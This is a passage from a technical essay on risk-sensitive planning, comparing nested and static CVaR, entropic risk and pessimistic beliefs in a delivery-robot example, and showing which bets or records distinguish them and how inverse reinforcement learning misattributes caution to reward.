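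A stronger condition is that the permitted set contains one distribution that is worst in every state and for every action. The agent can then plan throughout the problem as a risk-neutral agent that believes this distribution. This condition holds when the same direction of disturbance is always harmful, as more accidents are under all three car insurance options in the earlier example.

Random choice can also restore the saddle point, but only if the adversary must commit before it sees the result. An agent that sets the dial to 0 or 1 with equal probability expects 1/2 whatever the coin's odds. Wang and colleagues also study this kind of adversary, which makes one joint choice for all the actions in a state. They examine 36 combinations of what each side can remember and which choices it has. The robust Bellman equation fails in five, all with this more restricted adversary. In their counterexamples,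 the agent can learn from experience which dynamics it faces, and the Bellman equation does not account for this learning.

### Applying the measure once to the total

Static CVaR has a dual representation too, but the adversary works under a different constraint. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, prove that static CVaR equals the worst expected total when the adversary has a limited budget for distorting the dynamics. Let δ_t be the factor by which it multiplies the probability of the transition at step t. Along every possible trajectory, these factors must satisfy

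$$\delta_1 \times \delta_2 \times \cdots \times \delta_T \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

At a level of 0.10 the budget is 10. The nested adversary can multiply the crash probability by 10 on each trip, which raises the probability of a double crash from 0.01 to 1. The static adversary can raise it only to 0.1. It puts the other 0.9 on trajectories with one crash, and it can split the 0.9 between the two trips in any way, because the total is −10 whichever trip has the crash. If the split is even, the first trip has a crash probability of 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. After a crash, the second trip has a crash probability of 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. After a safe first trip, a crash on the second is certain.

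A risk-neutral robot would need those same beliefs to reach −13 this way, and its beliefs about the second trip would depend on how the first one went. Because there is a tie, though, other beliefs also give −13. For example, the adversary could leave the chance of a crash on the first trip at 0.1 and make a crash on the second certain, whatever happened on the first.

At a level of 0.25, the worst quarter of totals contains every trajectory with a crash and some of those with two safe arrivals, so only one distribution gives the lowest expected reward. Under that distribution, the probability of a crash on the second trip is 0.1 after a crash on the first and 0.6 after a safe arrival, so it must depend on history.

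| Robot | Value of two fast trips | Crash probability, first trip | Second trip, after a crash | Second trip, after a safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, accurate beliefs | 14 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nested CVaR, level 0.10 | −40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Static CVaR, level 0.10, ties split evenly | −13 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Nested CVaR, level 0.25 | −4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Static CVaR, level 0.25 | −4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

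At 0.25, the nested and static values happen to be equal, although the probabilities behind them differ. At 0.10, the gap between the two values grows quickly with the number of trips. Ten fast trips have a mean of 70, a static value of about 14.6 and a nested value of −200. Chow and colleagues call nested risk very conservative because the worst can happen at every step.

However, static risk is sometimes more cautious than nested risk. Suppose a robot has a 0.1 chance of losing 3 and a 0.9 chance of being sent down a risky road, where it loses 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. At a level of 0.25, the nested value is −4 and the static value is −4.8. The static adversary can lower the chance of the risky road from 0.9 to 0.6, which lets it multiply the chance of a loss on that road by 6, whereas the nested adversary can multiply it by at most 4.

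Entropic risk avoids the dependence on history. Osogami uses the fact that, without discounting, applying entropic risk at every step gives the same value as applying it once to the total reward. With θ = 0.1, two fast trips are worth about −1.35 under both methods, and the adversary sets the crash probability to about 0.69 on each trip, whether or not the first one ended in a crash.

### The remaining risk level

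A robot with static CVaR can still evaluate a plan step by step, provided that it keeps track of its risk level. Chow and colleagues use a formula by Pflug and Pichler, which for a fixed plan with total reward Z becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z \mid s) = \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \xi(s')\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha \xi(s')}(Z \mid s').$$

The adversary multiplies the probability of each next state s′ by a factor ξ(s′) between 0 and 1/α, chosen so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Once the robot reaches s′, its risk level becomes αξ(s′). If the adversary made that state more likely, it used up some of its budget, so the robot's new risk level is higher, which means less cautious.

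For the two fast trips at a level of 0.10, the even split multiplies the probability of a crash on the first trip by 5.5 and that of a safe arrival by 0.5. After a crash, the remaining level is 0.55 and the second trip is worth about 4.5. After a safe arrival, the level is 0.05 and the second trip is worth −20. Averaging the two-trip totals with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 gives −13 again.

Chow and colleagues went further and claimed that the robot could find the best plan by choosing the best action for each state and remaining level. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that this can fail, because the method assumes a saddle point that may not exist.

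A small example reproduces the error. A fair coin flip determines whether the robot receives 7 or goes to the fork, where it chooses between the safe road and the fast road. The robot uses static CVaR at a level of 0.5. Planning to take the safe road is worth 5, because the worst half of outcomes are all worth 5. Planning to take the fast road is worth 4.3. The step-by-step method returns 5.8, more than either plan can achieve, because it lets the robot choose a road after the adversary has divided up the risk level. The adversary actually responds to the robot's complete plan. At the division the method finds, the remaining level at the fork is 0.6 and both roads look equally good, so the robot might pick the worse plan.

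Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace such errors to conflicting requirements on how the risk level is divided among future states. They also construct a decision problem in which no single policy is optimal for every initial risk level. The faulty step is in the search for a best plan, so the budget result and the formula for a fixed plan still hold.

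A sound method keeps track of the reward so far instead. It uses another formula for CVaR,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_t \Big\{\, t - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(t - X,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

For a given target t, the robot looks for the plan with the smallest expected shortfall below t. It can do this with ordinary dynamic programming if the state includes the total reward so far. It then compares the results for different targets. Tamar and colleagues point out that this total is the only extra information the robot needs to optimise static CVaR.

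### What an observer would see

Suppose roadworks close the safe road on the first trip, so the robot has to take the fast one. The safe road, worth 5, is open again for the second trip. The robot uses static CVaR at level 0.25 and can base its second choice on how the first trip went.

| Road after a crash | Road after a safe arrival | Static CVaR of the total at level 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Safe | 3.8 |
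| Safe | Safe | 3 |
| Fast | Fast | −4 |
| Safe | Fast | −4.8 |

The best plan is to take the fast road after a crash and the safe road after a safe arrival. The best target t for this plan is 15. After a safe arrival, the robot has 10 and can reach exactly 15 by taking the safe road. After a crash, it has −20 and cannot reach 15 on either road, so it takes the road with the higher average. A crash raises the remaining level from 0.25 to 1, which makes the robot risk-neutral, and a safe arrival lowers the level to 1/6.

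This plan is not time consistent. If the robot forgot its first trip and applied CVaR at 0.25 to the second trip alone, it would value the fast road at −2 and always take the safe one. A nested robot at this level does the same. A risk-neutral robot that always puts the crash probability at 0.4 makes the same choices as the nested robot, so an observer could easily conclude that the nested robot has a stable but wrong model of the world. But this apparent model can change when the rewards change, because the adversary's choice depends on which outcomes are bad for the robot.

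The static robot's choices depend on past rewards even though the road and its true odds are the same. A risk-neutral robot with a fixed belief about the crash probability could not strictly prefer the fast road after a crash and the safe road after a safe arrival, but one whose belief changes with history could. With the probabilities in the last row of the earlier table, it would expect a crash with probability 0.1 after a crash and 0.6 after a safe arrival. It would seem to commit the gambler's fallacy, the mistake of thinking that an accident is less likely because one has just happened. A robot learning how dangerous the road is would normally become more careful after a crash.

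An observer who does not record the first trip would miss all of this. Over many days, the static robot takes the fast road on a tenth of its second trips. If the observer treats these choices as noise, using the standard formula with σ = 1, the fast road appears to be worth about 2.8. Assuming risk neutrality and the original rewards, the observer would infer that the robot believes the crash probability is about 0.24, although the robot used the correct probability of 0.1 throughout.

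The traces can also disappear. At a level of 0.10, the robot still strictly prefers the fast road after a crash, but after a safe arrival either road gives the whole plan a value of −13. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, shows that several policies can achieve the optimal CVaR and proposes choosing the one with the highest expected reward. A robot that breaks the tie this way also takes the fast road after a safe arrival, because the fast road averages 7 and the other road averages 5. On its second trips, it then behaves exactly like a risk-neutral robot with accurate beliefs.

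## Which choices would tell risk aversion from pessimistic belief?

By the duality theorem, a coherent risk-averse agent assigns every option the same value as a risk-neutral agent whose adversary reacts to each option, so an observer cannot tell them apart by their choices. A fixed pessimistic belief, however, can explain the risk-averse agent's choices from some sets of options but not from others, so an observer who controls the options can look for sets where no such belief fits the choices.

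Suppose three versions of the delivery robot all value the fast road at −2, so they take the safe road, which is worth 5. The CVaR robot knows the crash probability is 0.1 and uses a level of 0.25. The pessimist is risk-neutral and believes the probability is 0.4. The crash-averse robot is risk-neutral and has accurate beliefs, but values a crash at −110.

### Opposite bets

Suppose the robots stay on the safe road and bet on another vehicle that takes the fast road with the same odds of crashing. A crash ticket gives a reward of 1 if that vehicle crashes, and a no-crash ticket gives a reward of 1 if it arrives safely.

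A safe arrival is the bad outcome for the holder of a crash ticket. The worst quarter of outcomes therefore consists entirely of safe arrivals, and the CVaR robot values the ticket at 0. For the no-crash ticket, the worst quarter contains all the crashes plus safe arrivals with a total probability of 0.15, so the robot values it at 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. The adversary lowers the crash probability to 0 for the crash ticket and raises it to 0.4 for the no-crash ticket.

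The pessimist uses 0.4 both times and values the tickets at 0.4 and 0.6. The crash-averse robot values them at 0.1 and 0.9. In both cases the values add up to 1, as they must for any risk-neutral agent with a single belief, because the two tickets together always pay 1. The CVaR robot also values the pair at 1, but its values for the separate tickets add up to only 0.6.

Two choices can therefore rule out every fixed belief. The observer offers the robot a choice between a crash ticket and a certain reward of 0.3, then between a no-crash ticket and a certain reward of 0.65. The CVaR robot takes the certain reward both times. A risk-neutral agent would do so the first time only if it believed the crash probability was 0.3 or less, and the second time only if it believed the probability was 0.35 or more, so no fixed belief can explain both choices.

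If the robot's choices are noisy, the observer would learn little from such small prizes. Under the standard formula with σ = 1, a robot that values one option at 0 and another at 0.3 picks the better one only about 57 percent of the time. If the observer multiplies all the prizes by 100, the gap in value grows to 30 and errors almost disappear.

The bet also has to be about a crash that does not otherwise affect the robot. Suppose the CVaR robot is already on the fast road, and the ticket pays if the robot itself crashes, so it works as insurance. A crash is now worth −19, and the trip is worth 0.4 × (−19) + 0.6 × 10 = −1.6. The crash ticket has added 0.4 to the value of the trip, and a no-crash ticket would add 0.6. These are the pessimist's values, so an observer who sold the robot tickets on its own trip would see no difference between the CVaR robot and the pessimist.

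### Options that rank the outcomes alike

The opposite tickets separate the robots because the better outcome under one ticket is the worse outcome under the other. Options are comonotone if, whenever one outcome is better than another under one option, it is at least as good under all the others. Among comonotone options, an agent that uses CVaR is indistinguishable from one with a fixed pessimistic belief.

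CVaR fills its worst share from the worst outcome upwards, so how much probability it takes from each outcome depends on the order of the outcomes and their reference probabilities, but not on the size of the rewards. If the order is the same for every option, the adversary can pick the same distribution every time, and a risk-neutral agent that believes this distribution makes the same choices as the CVaR agent. At the fork, an observer could vary the rewards for a safe arrival, a crash and the safe road, but the CVaR robot would still act as if the crash probability were 0.4, as long as a crash remained worse than a safe arrival.

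The same is true of a robot that applies CVaR at every step of a longer task. In each state, the adversary's choice depends on how the robot ranks the possible next states by reward plus discounted value. One set of pessimistic dynamics therefore reproduces the robot's behaviour under every reward function that preserves these rankings. If a reward function reverses some of the rankings, the same dynamics may predict the wrong actions.

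Choices can distinguish other coherent risk measures from a single pessimistic belief even without a reversal. For example, if a crash, a late arrival and a punctual arrival are equally likely, the robot that subtracts the typical shortfall from the mean, with λ = 1, values a ticket that pays 3 for a punctual arrival at about 0.18 and a ticket that pays 3 for any arrival at about 0.85. It values the two together at about 1.27, more than the sum of their separate values, 1.03. An agent with a single belief would value the pair at the sum. CVaR does too, since at a level of 0.5 it values the tickets at 0 and 1 separately and at 1 together.

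Economists have the same difficulty with insurance data. In *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) compare mistaken beliefs with rank-dependent probability weighting, in which an outcome's weight depends on its place in the ranking as well as its probability. Most field studies involve a single event that is always bad, as in insurance, or always good, as in gambling. The ranking never changes, so the two models fit equally well. Barseghyan and colleagues propose separating them with choices that involve at least two such events whose ranking differs between options.

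Their example is a person who insures against two kinds of loss and chooses a deductible for each. Under mistaken beliefs, the weight on a loss doesn't depend on the deductibles, but under rank-dependent weighting it falls when that loss no longer has the higher deductible. With their weighting function, a loss with probability 9.1 percent has a weight of about 0.15 if its deductible is the higher of the two and about 0.04 if it is the lower. This drop encourages people to choose equal deductibles.

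They simulated 5,000 such agents choosing from four deductibles. The correlation between an agent's two deductibles was 0.70 under rank-dependent weighting and 0.05 under mistaken beliefs. Even the mistaken-belief model that best fit the rank-dependent choices produced a correlation of only 0.03. So the test can work in principle, provided that people ignore the chance of suffering both losses, as the model assumes.

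Barseghyan and colleagues note that the test fails when weights are proportional to probabilities, because changing the ranking then has no effect on the weights. This matters for CVaR, a form of rank-dependent weighting whose weights are proportional as long as the total probability of a loss is no greater than α. If α is 0.25, a person facing two losses, each with a probability of 9.1 percent, multiplies both probabilities by four, whichever deductible is higher. The person then makes the same choices as a risk-neutral person who overestimates both risks fourfold. If α is 0.1, the higher deductible gets a weight of 0.91 and the lower one 0.09, so the test works.

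### Certain outcomes and different stakes

Choices that involve no risk can show how bad a crash is for the robot. The observer could offer the robot extra trips on the safe road, each worth 5, in return for a crash that is sure to happen. Five extra trips would be enough for the CVaR robot and the pessimist, because 25 outweighs the loss of 20. The crash-averse robot would want at least 23 trips. Neither beliefs about the road nor attitudes to risk affect these answers, because the outcomes are guaranteed and a coherent risk measure values a guaranteed reward at exactly that reward.

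The observer has to assume that a guaranteed crash is as bad as one the robot only risked, and that rewards from separate trips add up. The observer also needs a known reward, such as the 5 for a safe trip, because otherwise choices between guaranteed outcomes show only which outcome the robot prefers, not by how much.

A curved utility of money needs a different test. *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, by Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, explains that most studies of risk-taking outside the laboratory use expected utility theory, in which people's attitudes to risk can differ because of the curvature of their utility or their subjective beliefs. Changing the stakes can separate the two. If every amount of money at the fork is cut to a tenth, the robot with the utility function √(x + 20) has an expected utility of about 4.55 on the fast road and 4.53 on the safe one, so it switches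 to the fast road, as the entropic robot did. For the CVaR robot and the pessimist, all values shrink to a tenth, so their choices stay the same.

This indifference to scale also means that choices cannot reveal the overall size of a coherent agent's rewards. Majumdar and colleagues therefore fix the scale of the costs in advance, which does not affect the predicted choices.

The size of the prizes also matters for opposite bets. Curved utility can make the values of the two tickets add up to less than the prize, even if the agent has a single accurate belief. For the robot with the square-root utility, tickets that pay 1 are worth 0.998 in total, and tickets that pay 100 are worth about 92, so the shortfall nearly disappears when the prizes are small. Entropic risk at θ = 0.1 follows the same pattern, with totals of about 0.99 and 24. The CVaR robot's total is 60 percent of the prize at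 any size.

Changing the scale does not detect every curved utility function. An agent with no other wealth and the utility function √x values the tickets at 0.01 and 0.81 when they pay 1, and at 1 and 81 when they pay 100. The total is 82 percent of the prize in both cases, which could also be true of a coherent agent. Adding a guaranteed payment of 10 to each ticket distinguishes the two agents. The tickets that pay 1 then add a total of about 0.996 for the agent with utility √x, while the coherent agent's total does not change. In general, only a linear utility function passes both tests, so an observer can rule out curved utility by varying the scale and adding guaranteed payments.

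### Changing the crash probability

An observer might expect to separate the robots by making the road safer or more dangerous. If p is the true crash probability and is no greater than 0.25, the CVaR robot values the fast road at

$$\frac{-20p + 10(0.25 - p)}{0.25} = 10 - 120p.$$

A risk-neutral robot that always overstates the crash probability fourfold calculates 10 − 30 × 4p, and the crash-averse robot calculates 10(1 − p) − 110p. Both also equal 10 − 120p, so all three robots switch to the fast road when p falls below 1/24, or about 0.042. The robots continue to agree however often the observer changes p within this range.

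When the crash probability is above 0.25, the crash-averse robot values the fast road lower than the other two robots do. If half of all trips end in a crash, it values the road at −50. The CVaR robot's value never falls below −20, and neither does the pessimist's, because its estimate of the crash probability cannot exceed 1. A choice between the fast road and the safe road would not show this difference, because all three robots would still take the safe road. The observer would have to offer a worse alternative, such as a certain reward of −30, which only the crash-averse robot would choose over the fast road.

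Whether a pessimistic robot matches the CVaR robot also depends on how its belief changes with the true probability. A pessimistic robot might instead multiply the odds of a crash, the ratio of crashes to safe arrivals, by six, which also turns a true probability of 0.1 into a belief of 0.4. If the true probability falls to 0.04, this robot believes the probability is 0.2, values the fast road at 4 and still avoids it, while the CVaR robot values the road at 5.2 and takes it. The test can therefore rule out some kinds of pessimism, but an observer who doesn't know how the robot forms its beliefs cannot rule out pessimism altogether.

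### Certified odds

Telling the robots the true odds tests their beliefs more directly. If an inspector certifies the odds and all three robots believe the certificate, only the pessimist switches to the fast road.

Economists rely on this idea in the laboratory. Barseghyan and colleagues argue that people who are told an event has a 3 percent probability, but behave as if it were 7 percent, have not misperceived the risk. *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of households chose between lotteries for real money. On average, they gave too much weight to unlikely extreme outcomes. Dimmock and colleagues attribute these choices to preferences, not to a poor grasp of probability.

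This kind of weighting also exaggerates unlikely good outcomes, so it is not a coherent form of caution. The people who showed it most strongly tended to choose stocks that resembled lottery tickets. Such a person might, like the pessimist, value a crash ticket at more than its expected reward of 0.1, which an agent with accurate beliefs and a coherent aversion to risk would never do.

Choices over certified odds can tell risk aversion from pessimism only if the agent believes those odds apply to it. In *Decision-Making under Subjective Risk*, Gumen, Ok and Savochkin (2014) model agents who understand the stated probabilities but may form different beliefs about what will happen to them. A gambler, for example, may know that a coin is fair and yet feel sure of losing. Gumen and colleagues prove that an agent with standard monotonic preferences uses the stated probabilities without distortion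 if it is neutral towards ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the odds themselves. If such an agent does distort them, it must therefore have some other attitude to ambiguity, such as disliking it.

This result does not show that people who overweight stated probabilities feel unlucky. Gumen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary choices between lotteries reveal only part of the preferences in their model. To learn the rest, an observer would have to offer bets whose prizes are lotteries.

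If a robot refuses the fast road even after certification, opposite bets can provide more information. A pessimist that distrusts the inspector still believes the crash probability is 0.4, so it values the tickets at 0.4 and 0.6. A robot that expects to lose whichever side it bets on might value them at 0 and 0.6, like the CVaR robot. In everyday language this robot is pessimistic too, but its pessimism depends on the bet. Opposite bets can therefore rule out a fixed belief about the crash, but not a belief in one's own bad luck.

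### Learning from experience

An accident record can change beliefs without any need to trust an inspector. Suppose the pessimist's uncertainty about the crash probability has a Beta(4, 6) distribution, which is equivalent to having seen four crashes in ten earlier trips. Its mean is 0.4. After the robot sees a record of 100 crashes in 1,000 trips, the mean is

(4 + 100)/(10 + 1,000) ≈ 0.103.

The fast road is now worth about 6.9 to the robot, so it takes that road. Far fewer trips would have been enough, because after four crashes in 40 trips the estimate is 0.16, below the threshold of 1/6.

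A more confident pessimist learns more slowly. With a Beta(400, 600) prior, the same record of 1,000 trips lowers the estimate only to 0.25, and the robot would still avoid the fast road. Its choice would change only after more than 3,500 trips at the true crash rate. An observer who stopped after 1,000 trips could easily mistake its confident pessimism for risk aversion.

A pessimistic robot may also never see such a record, because it avoids the fast road and so collects no evidence about it. Its belief can stay wrong for years, so long and consistent avoidance is no reason to favour risk aversion as the explanation. The observer has to supply the record, let the robot watch other vehicles, or make it use the fast road for a while, as the roadworks did in the earlier example.

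If the robot changes its behaviour after seeing the record, its caution depended at least partly on what it believed about the odds. But that does not prove it held a single pessimistic belief, because a robot that considered many crash probabilities possible could respond the same way.

### What bets can reveal about the envelope

With two outcomes, the values of the two tickets determine the whole risk envelope if the agent is coherent and the prizes are in units of reward. The value of the crash ticket is the lowest crash probability in the envelope, and 1 minus the value of the no-crash ticket is the highest. For the CVaR robot, these probabilities are 0 and 0.4.

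With more outcomes, tickets on single events are still enough for CVaR. As Liebrich and Wang (2025) explain in *Eliciting reference measures of law-invariant functionals*, if a continuous measure such as CVaR values the sum of any two comonotone options at the sum of their separate values, its values for these tickets determine its value for everything else. Other coherent measures, such as the mean minus the typical shortfall, may require bets with more than two different payoffs.

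An observer who cannot design bets can still narrow down the envelope from ordinary choices if the rewards are known. Majumdar and colleagues derive a limit on the envelope from each observed choice. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, about 20 observations were enough to come close to the true envelope. Their model does not require the demonstrator to know the true probabilities. But the method recovers only the envelope, and the reference probability may remain unknown.

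Suppose another robot thinks the crash probability is 0.2 and uses CVaR at a level of 0.5. Its adversary can at most double each probability, so the crash probability can again be anything from 0 to 0.4. The robot with p = 0.1 and α = 0.25 has the same envelope, so the two robots agree on every bet about a crash, whatever the prizes. Any robot with a level up to 5/7 also has this envelope if the crash probability it believes is 0.4 times its level. An observer who knows the envelope exactly still cannot tell whether the robot is accurate and very averse to risk, or somewhat pessimistic and less averse to it.

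More detailed bets can resolve this if the observer assumes that the robot uses CVaR. Suppose the tickets also distinguish between four arrival times, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.25. The crash still has a probability of 0.1, so no outcome is likelier than the level of 0.25. The upper probability of an outcome is the highest one that the envelope allows, in this case p_i/α. The observer can find it by offering a ticket that pays 1 unless that outcome occurs, and subtracting the ticket's value from 1. Since the reference probabilities add up to 1, the upper probabilities add up to

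$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{\alpha} = \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

Here the upper probabilities are 0.4 for the crash and 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1 for the arrival times, which add up to 4. The level is therefore 1/4, and the reference probability of a crash is 0.4/4 = 0.1. If the robot with a level of 0.5 thinks that all five outcomes are equally likely, each has an upper probability of 0.4. These add up to 2, so the level is 1/2 and the reference probability of a crash is 0.4/2 = 0.2.

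With only two outcomes, the method fails because the probability of a safe arrival is greater than the level α. The formula would give safe arrival an upper probability of 3.6, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The upper probabilities therefore total only 1.4, which would wrongly suggest a level of about 0.71 and a reference probability of about 0.29. The observer does not know in advance how finely to divide the outcomes, but dividing them further raises the total until no outcome has a probability above α, after which the total stays the same.

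Liebrich and Wang describe this as a limiting procedure and prove a more general result. It applies to risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the reward under the reference probability, so an agent cares about a crash only because of its likelihood and its reward. It also requires that every event can be divided into smaller ones without limit, and they show by example that it fails with only two outcomes. Their motivating case is a regulator who knows which risk measure a bank uses but not the probabilities in the bank's internal model. They stress that their results are theoretical and do not provide a practical algorithm.

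For entropic risk, small bets are enough to find the reference probability, because the adversary's tilt shrinks with the stakes. Liebrich and Wang show that as a bet shrinks, its value per unit approaches its expected reward per unit under p, however strong the risk aversion. At θ = 0.1, a crash ticket that pays 1 is worth about 0.096, close to its expected reward of 0.1.

### Agents with a set of beliefs

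Recovering p this way assumes that the envelope comes from a risk measure of a particular form. The envelope may instead be the agent's set of beliefs, as in the Ellsberg example. Gilboa and Schmeidler characterised such agents in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989).

They start with preferences between options whose prizes are lotteries with known odds. They assume standard conditions such as continuity and monotonicity, and require that mixing two options with the same certain prospect never reverses the agent's preference between them. They also require that an agent indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. These conditions hold exactly when the agent maximises its lowest expected utility over a closed, convex set of distributions. Unless the agent is indifferent between all options, this set is unique. The utility function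 is unique except for its scale and zero point. *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors* (Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, 2000) characterises the same rule for options whose prizes need not be lotteries.

If we count utility as reward, any envelope could be such an agent's set of beliefs. A robot that thinks the crash probability may be anything from 0 to 0.4, and prepares for the worst, agrees with the CVaR robot on every bet about the crash. The two can still agree after the observer divides the outcomes more finely, because the first robot may have a set of beliefs about those outcomes too. That robot has no single reference probability for the observer to find.

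A bet unrelated to the road can separate the two. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads. The CVaR robot values it at 0, because the coin always lands tails in the worst quarter of outcomes. A Gilboa-Schmeidler agent values it at 0.5, because it uses ordinary expected utility when it knows the odds. Certified odds for the road also separate them, because they reduce the Gilboa-Schmeidler agent's set of beliefs to the single value 0.1. It then takes the fast road, while the CVaR robot still refuses.

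Some agents may dislike both known risks and unknown odds. *Allais, Ellsberg, and preferences for hedging* (2017) shows that a preference for hedging does not guarantee the behaviour in the Ellsberg paradox if an agent also departs from expected utility when the odds are known. The CVaR robot is an example. It prefers to hedge, since it values the two opposite tickets more together than separately, but it does not favour known odds. It values the fair-coin ticket at 0 and the no-crash ticket at 0.6. An observer therefore needs bets with both known and unknown odds to find out how much each dislike contributes to an agent's caution.

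The table compares five robots, all of which take the safe road at the original fork. The robot with a set of beliefs considers crash probabilities from 0 to 0.4. The robot with curved utility has accurate beliefs and the utility function √(x + 20). Ticket values are rounded to one decimal place.

| Test | CVaR, level 0.25 | Single belief of 0.4 | Set of beliefs | Crash worth −110 | Curved utility | Assumption behind the test |
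|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of crash and no-crash tickets that pay 1 | 0 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 and 0.6 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 | The crash does not otherwise affect the robot |
| Value of a certain crash | −20 | −20 | −20 | −110 | −20 | A crash is equally bad whether certain or risked |
| Road chosen with all stakes cut to a tenth | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Fast | The observer can scale every outcome, including the crash |
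| Road chosen if the true crash probability falls to 0.04 | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | Pessimistic beliefs fall in proportion |
| Road chosen after certification of the odds | Safe | Fast | Fast | Safe | Safe | The robot believes the certificate and applies it to itself |
| Road chosen after a long accident record | Safe | Fast | Fast | Safe | Safe | The robot sees the record and is not too confident to learn from it |
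| Value of a fair-coin ticket that pays 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The robot accepts that the coin is fair |

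## What does standard reward inference conclude from a cautious demonstrator?

An observer who can design bets can rule out some explanations of caution, but often the observer has only a record of past behaviour. Skalse and Abate note that most work in IRL interprets such a record by assuming that the demonstrator is risk-neutral. Most work usually also assumes that the demonstrator plans with the true dynamics. If the demonstrator is cautious because it is pessimistic or risk-averse, a method that makes both assumptions can attribute that caution only to the reward.

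### The inferred penalty

Suppose a demonstrator has the reward r and plans with believed dynamics p̂, while the true dynamics are p. Let Q(s,a) be the value it assigns to taking action a in state s:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

It chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ). With this kind of noise, the value V(s) of a state is σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), a smoothed version of the highest action value. The observer looks for a reward r̂ that gives the same action values under the true dynamics:

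$$Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

Setting the two expressions equal gives

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \gamma \Big[ \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') - \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

The bracketed term is the amount by which the demonstrator underestimates its prospects after taking the action. The observer subtracts this amount from the reward and concludes that the demonstrator dislikes the action itself.

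At the delivery robot's fork, the fast road leads to either a crash, worth −20, or a safe arrival, worth 10. Taking the road has no reward of its own, and there is no discounting. The true expected value of taking it is 7, but the robot that believes the crash probability is 0.4 values it at −2. Standard reward inference therefore assigns taking the road a reward of 0 − (7 + 2) = −9.

The robot that uses CVaR at level 0.25 also values the road at −2, so the observer infers the same toll. If a demonstrator applies a coherent risk measure at every step, the penalty is γ times the difference between the mean and the risk-adjusted value of what comes next.

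Unlike a real dislike of the road, the toll depends on what the robot stands to gain or lose. It equals the error in the crash probability times the gap between the two outcomes, which is 0.3 × 30 = 9. If the reward for a safe arrival rises to 20, the gap grows to 40 and the toll should be 12. An observer who still uses 9 values the fast road at 16 − 9 = 7 and predicts that the robot will take it, but the pessimistic robot values it at 4 and stays on the safe road.

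The observer can also mistake pessimism about an event for a liking for bets on it. A ticket that pays 1 if another vehicle crashes has an expected reward of 0.1, but the pessimist values it at 0.4, so the observer infers a bonus of 0.3 for holding it. For the CVaR robot, the observer infers a penalty of 0.1 for holding the crash ticket and 0.3 for holding the no-crash ticket.

### Any dynamics can fit

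The derivation works whether or not p is the true dynamics. For any dynamics, subtracting the discounted average of V under those dynamics from Q(s,a) gives a reward that produces the same action values and behaviour. So if the reward can depend freely on the state and action, a perfect fit in one environment is no evidence that the observer is right about the demonstrator's beliefs.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V is not identifiable either. For a policy π that gives every action a positive probability, any function v of the state has exactly one matching reward:

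$$r_v(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Each of these rewards produces π under the dynamics p, and v is then the agent's value function. With n states, the observer can freely choose the n values of v. Choosing the demonstrator's own V gives the toll. Choosing v = 0 gives σ log π(a | s), which doesn't contain the dynamics. This reward fits any policy perfectly, whatever the demonstrator believes, because it is higher for actions that the demonstrator takes more often. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly make a choice of this kind and so treat the demonstrator as if it cared only about immediate rewards.

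A long enough record reveals both the demonstrator's policy and the true dynamics. It shows how often trips ended in a crash, but not how often the demonstrator expected them to, and the two frequencies may differ.

### Where does the penalty go?

A reward may also depend on how an action turns out. The observer can then move the penalty from the road to its outcomes without changing the predicted choice, because the prediction depends only on the average reward under p. The crash reward of −110 therefore fits the choice as well as the toll does. So does a reward of 0 instead of 10 for arriving safely, which lowers the average by 0.9 × 10 = 9.

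Another way to divide the penalty is to multiply each outcome's reward by the ratio of its believed probability to its true probability. The ratio is 0.4/0.1 = 4 for a crash and 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 for a safe arrival, so the rewards become −80 and about 6.67. Their average under the true probabilities is again −2. This method works for every bet on the crash because expected reward is the sum of each outcome's probability times its reward, and moving a factor from the probability to the reward leaves each product unchanged.

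Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Suppose the tickets pay in credits, and a robot with accurate beliefs values a credit at 4 if there is a crash and at 2/3 if there is none. It values the crash ticket at 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and the no-crash ticket at 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, just as the pessimist does. A guaranteed credit is worth 1 to both robots, so we cannot distinguish them by their choices between bets in credits.

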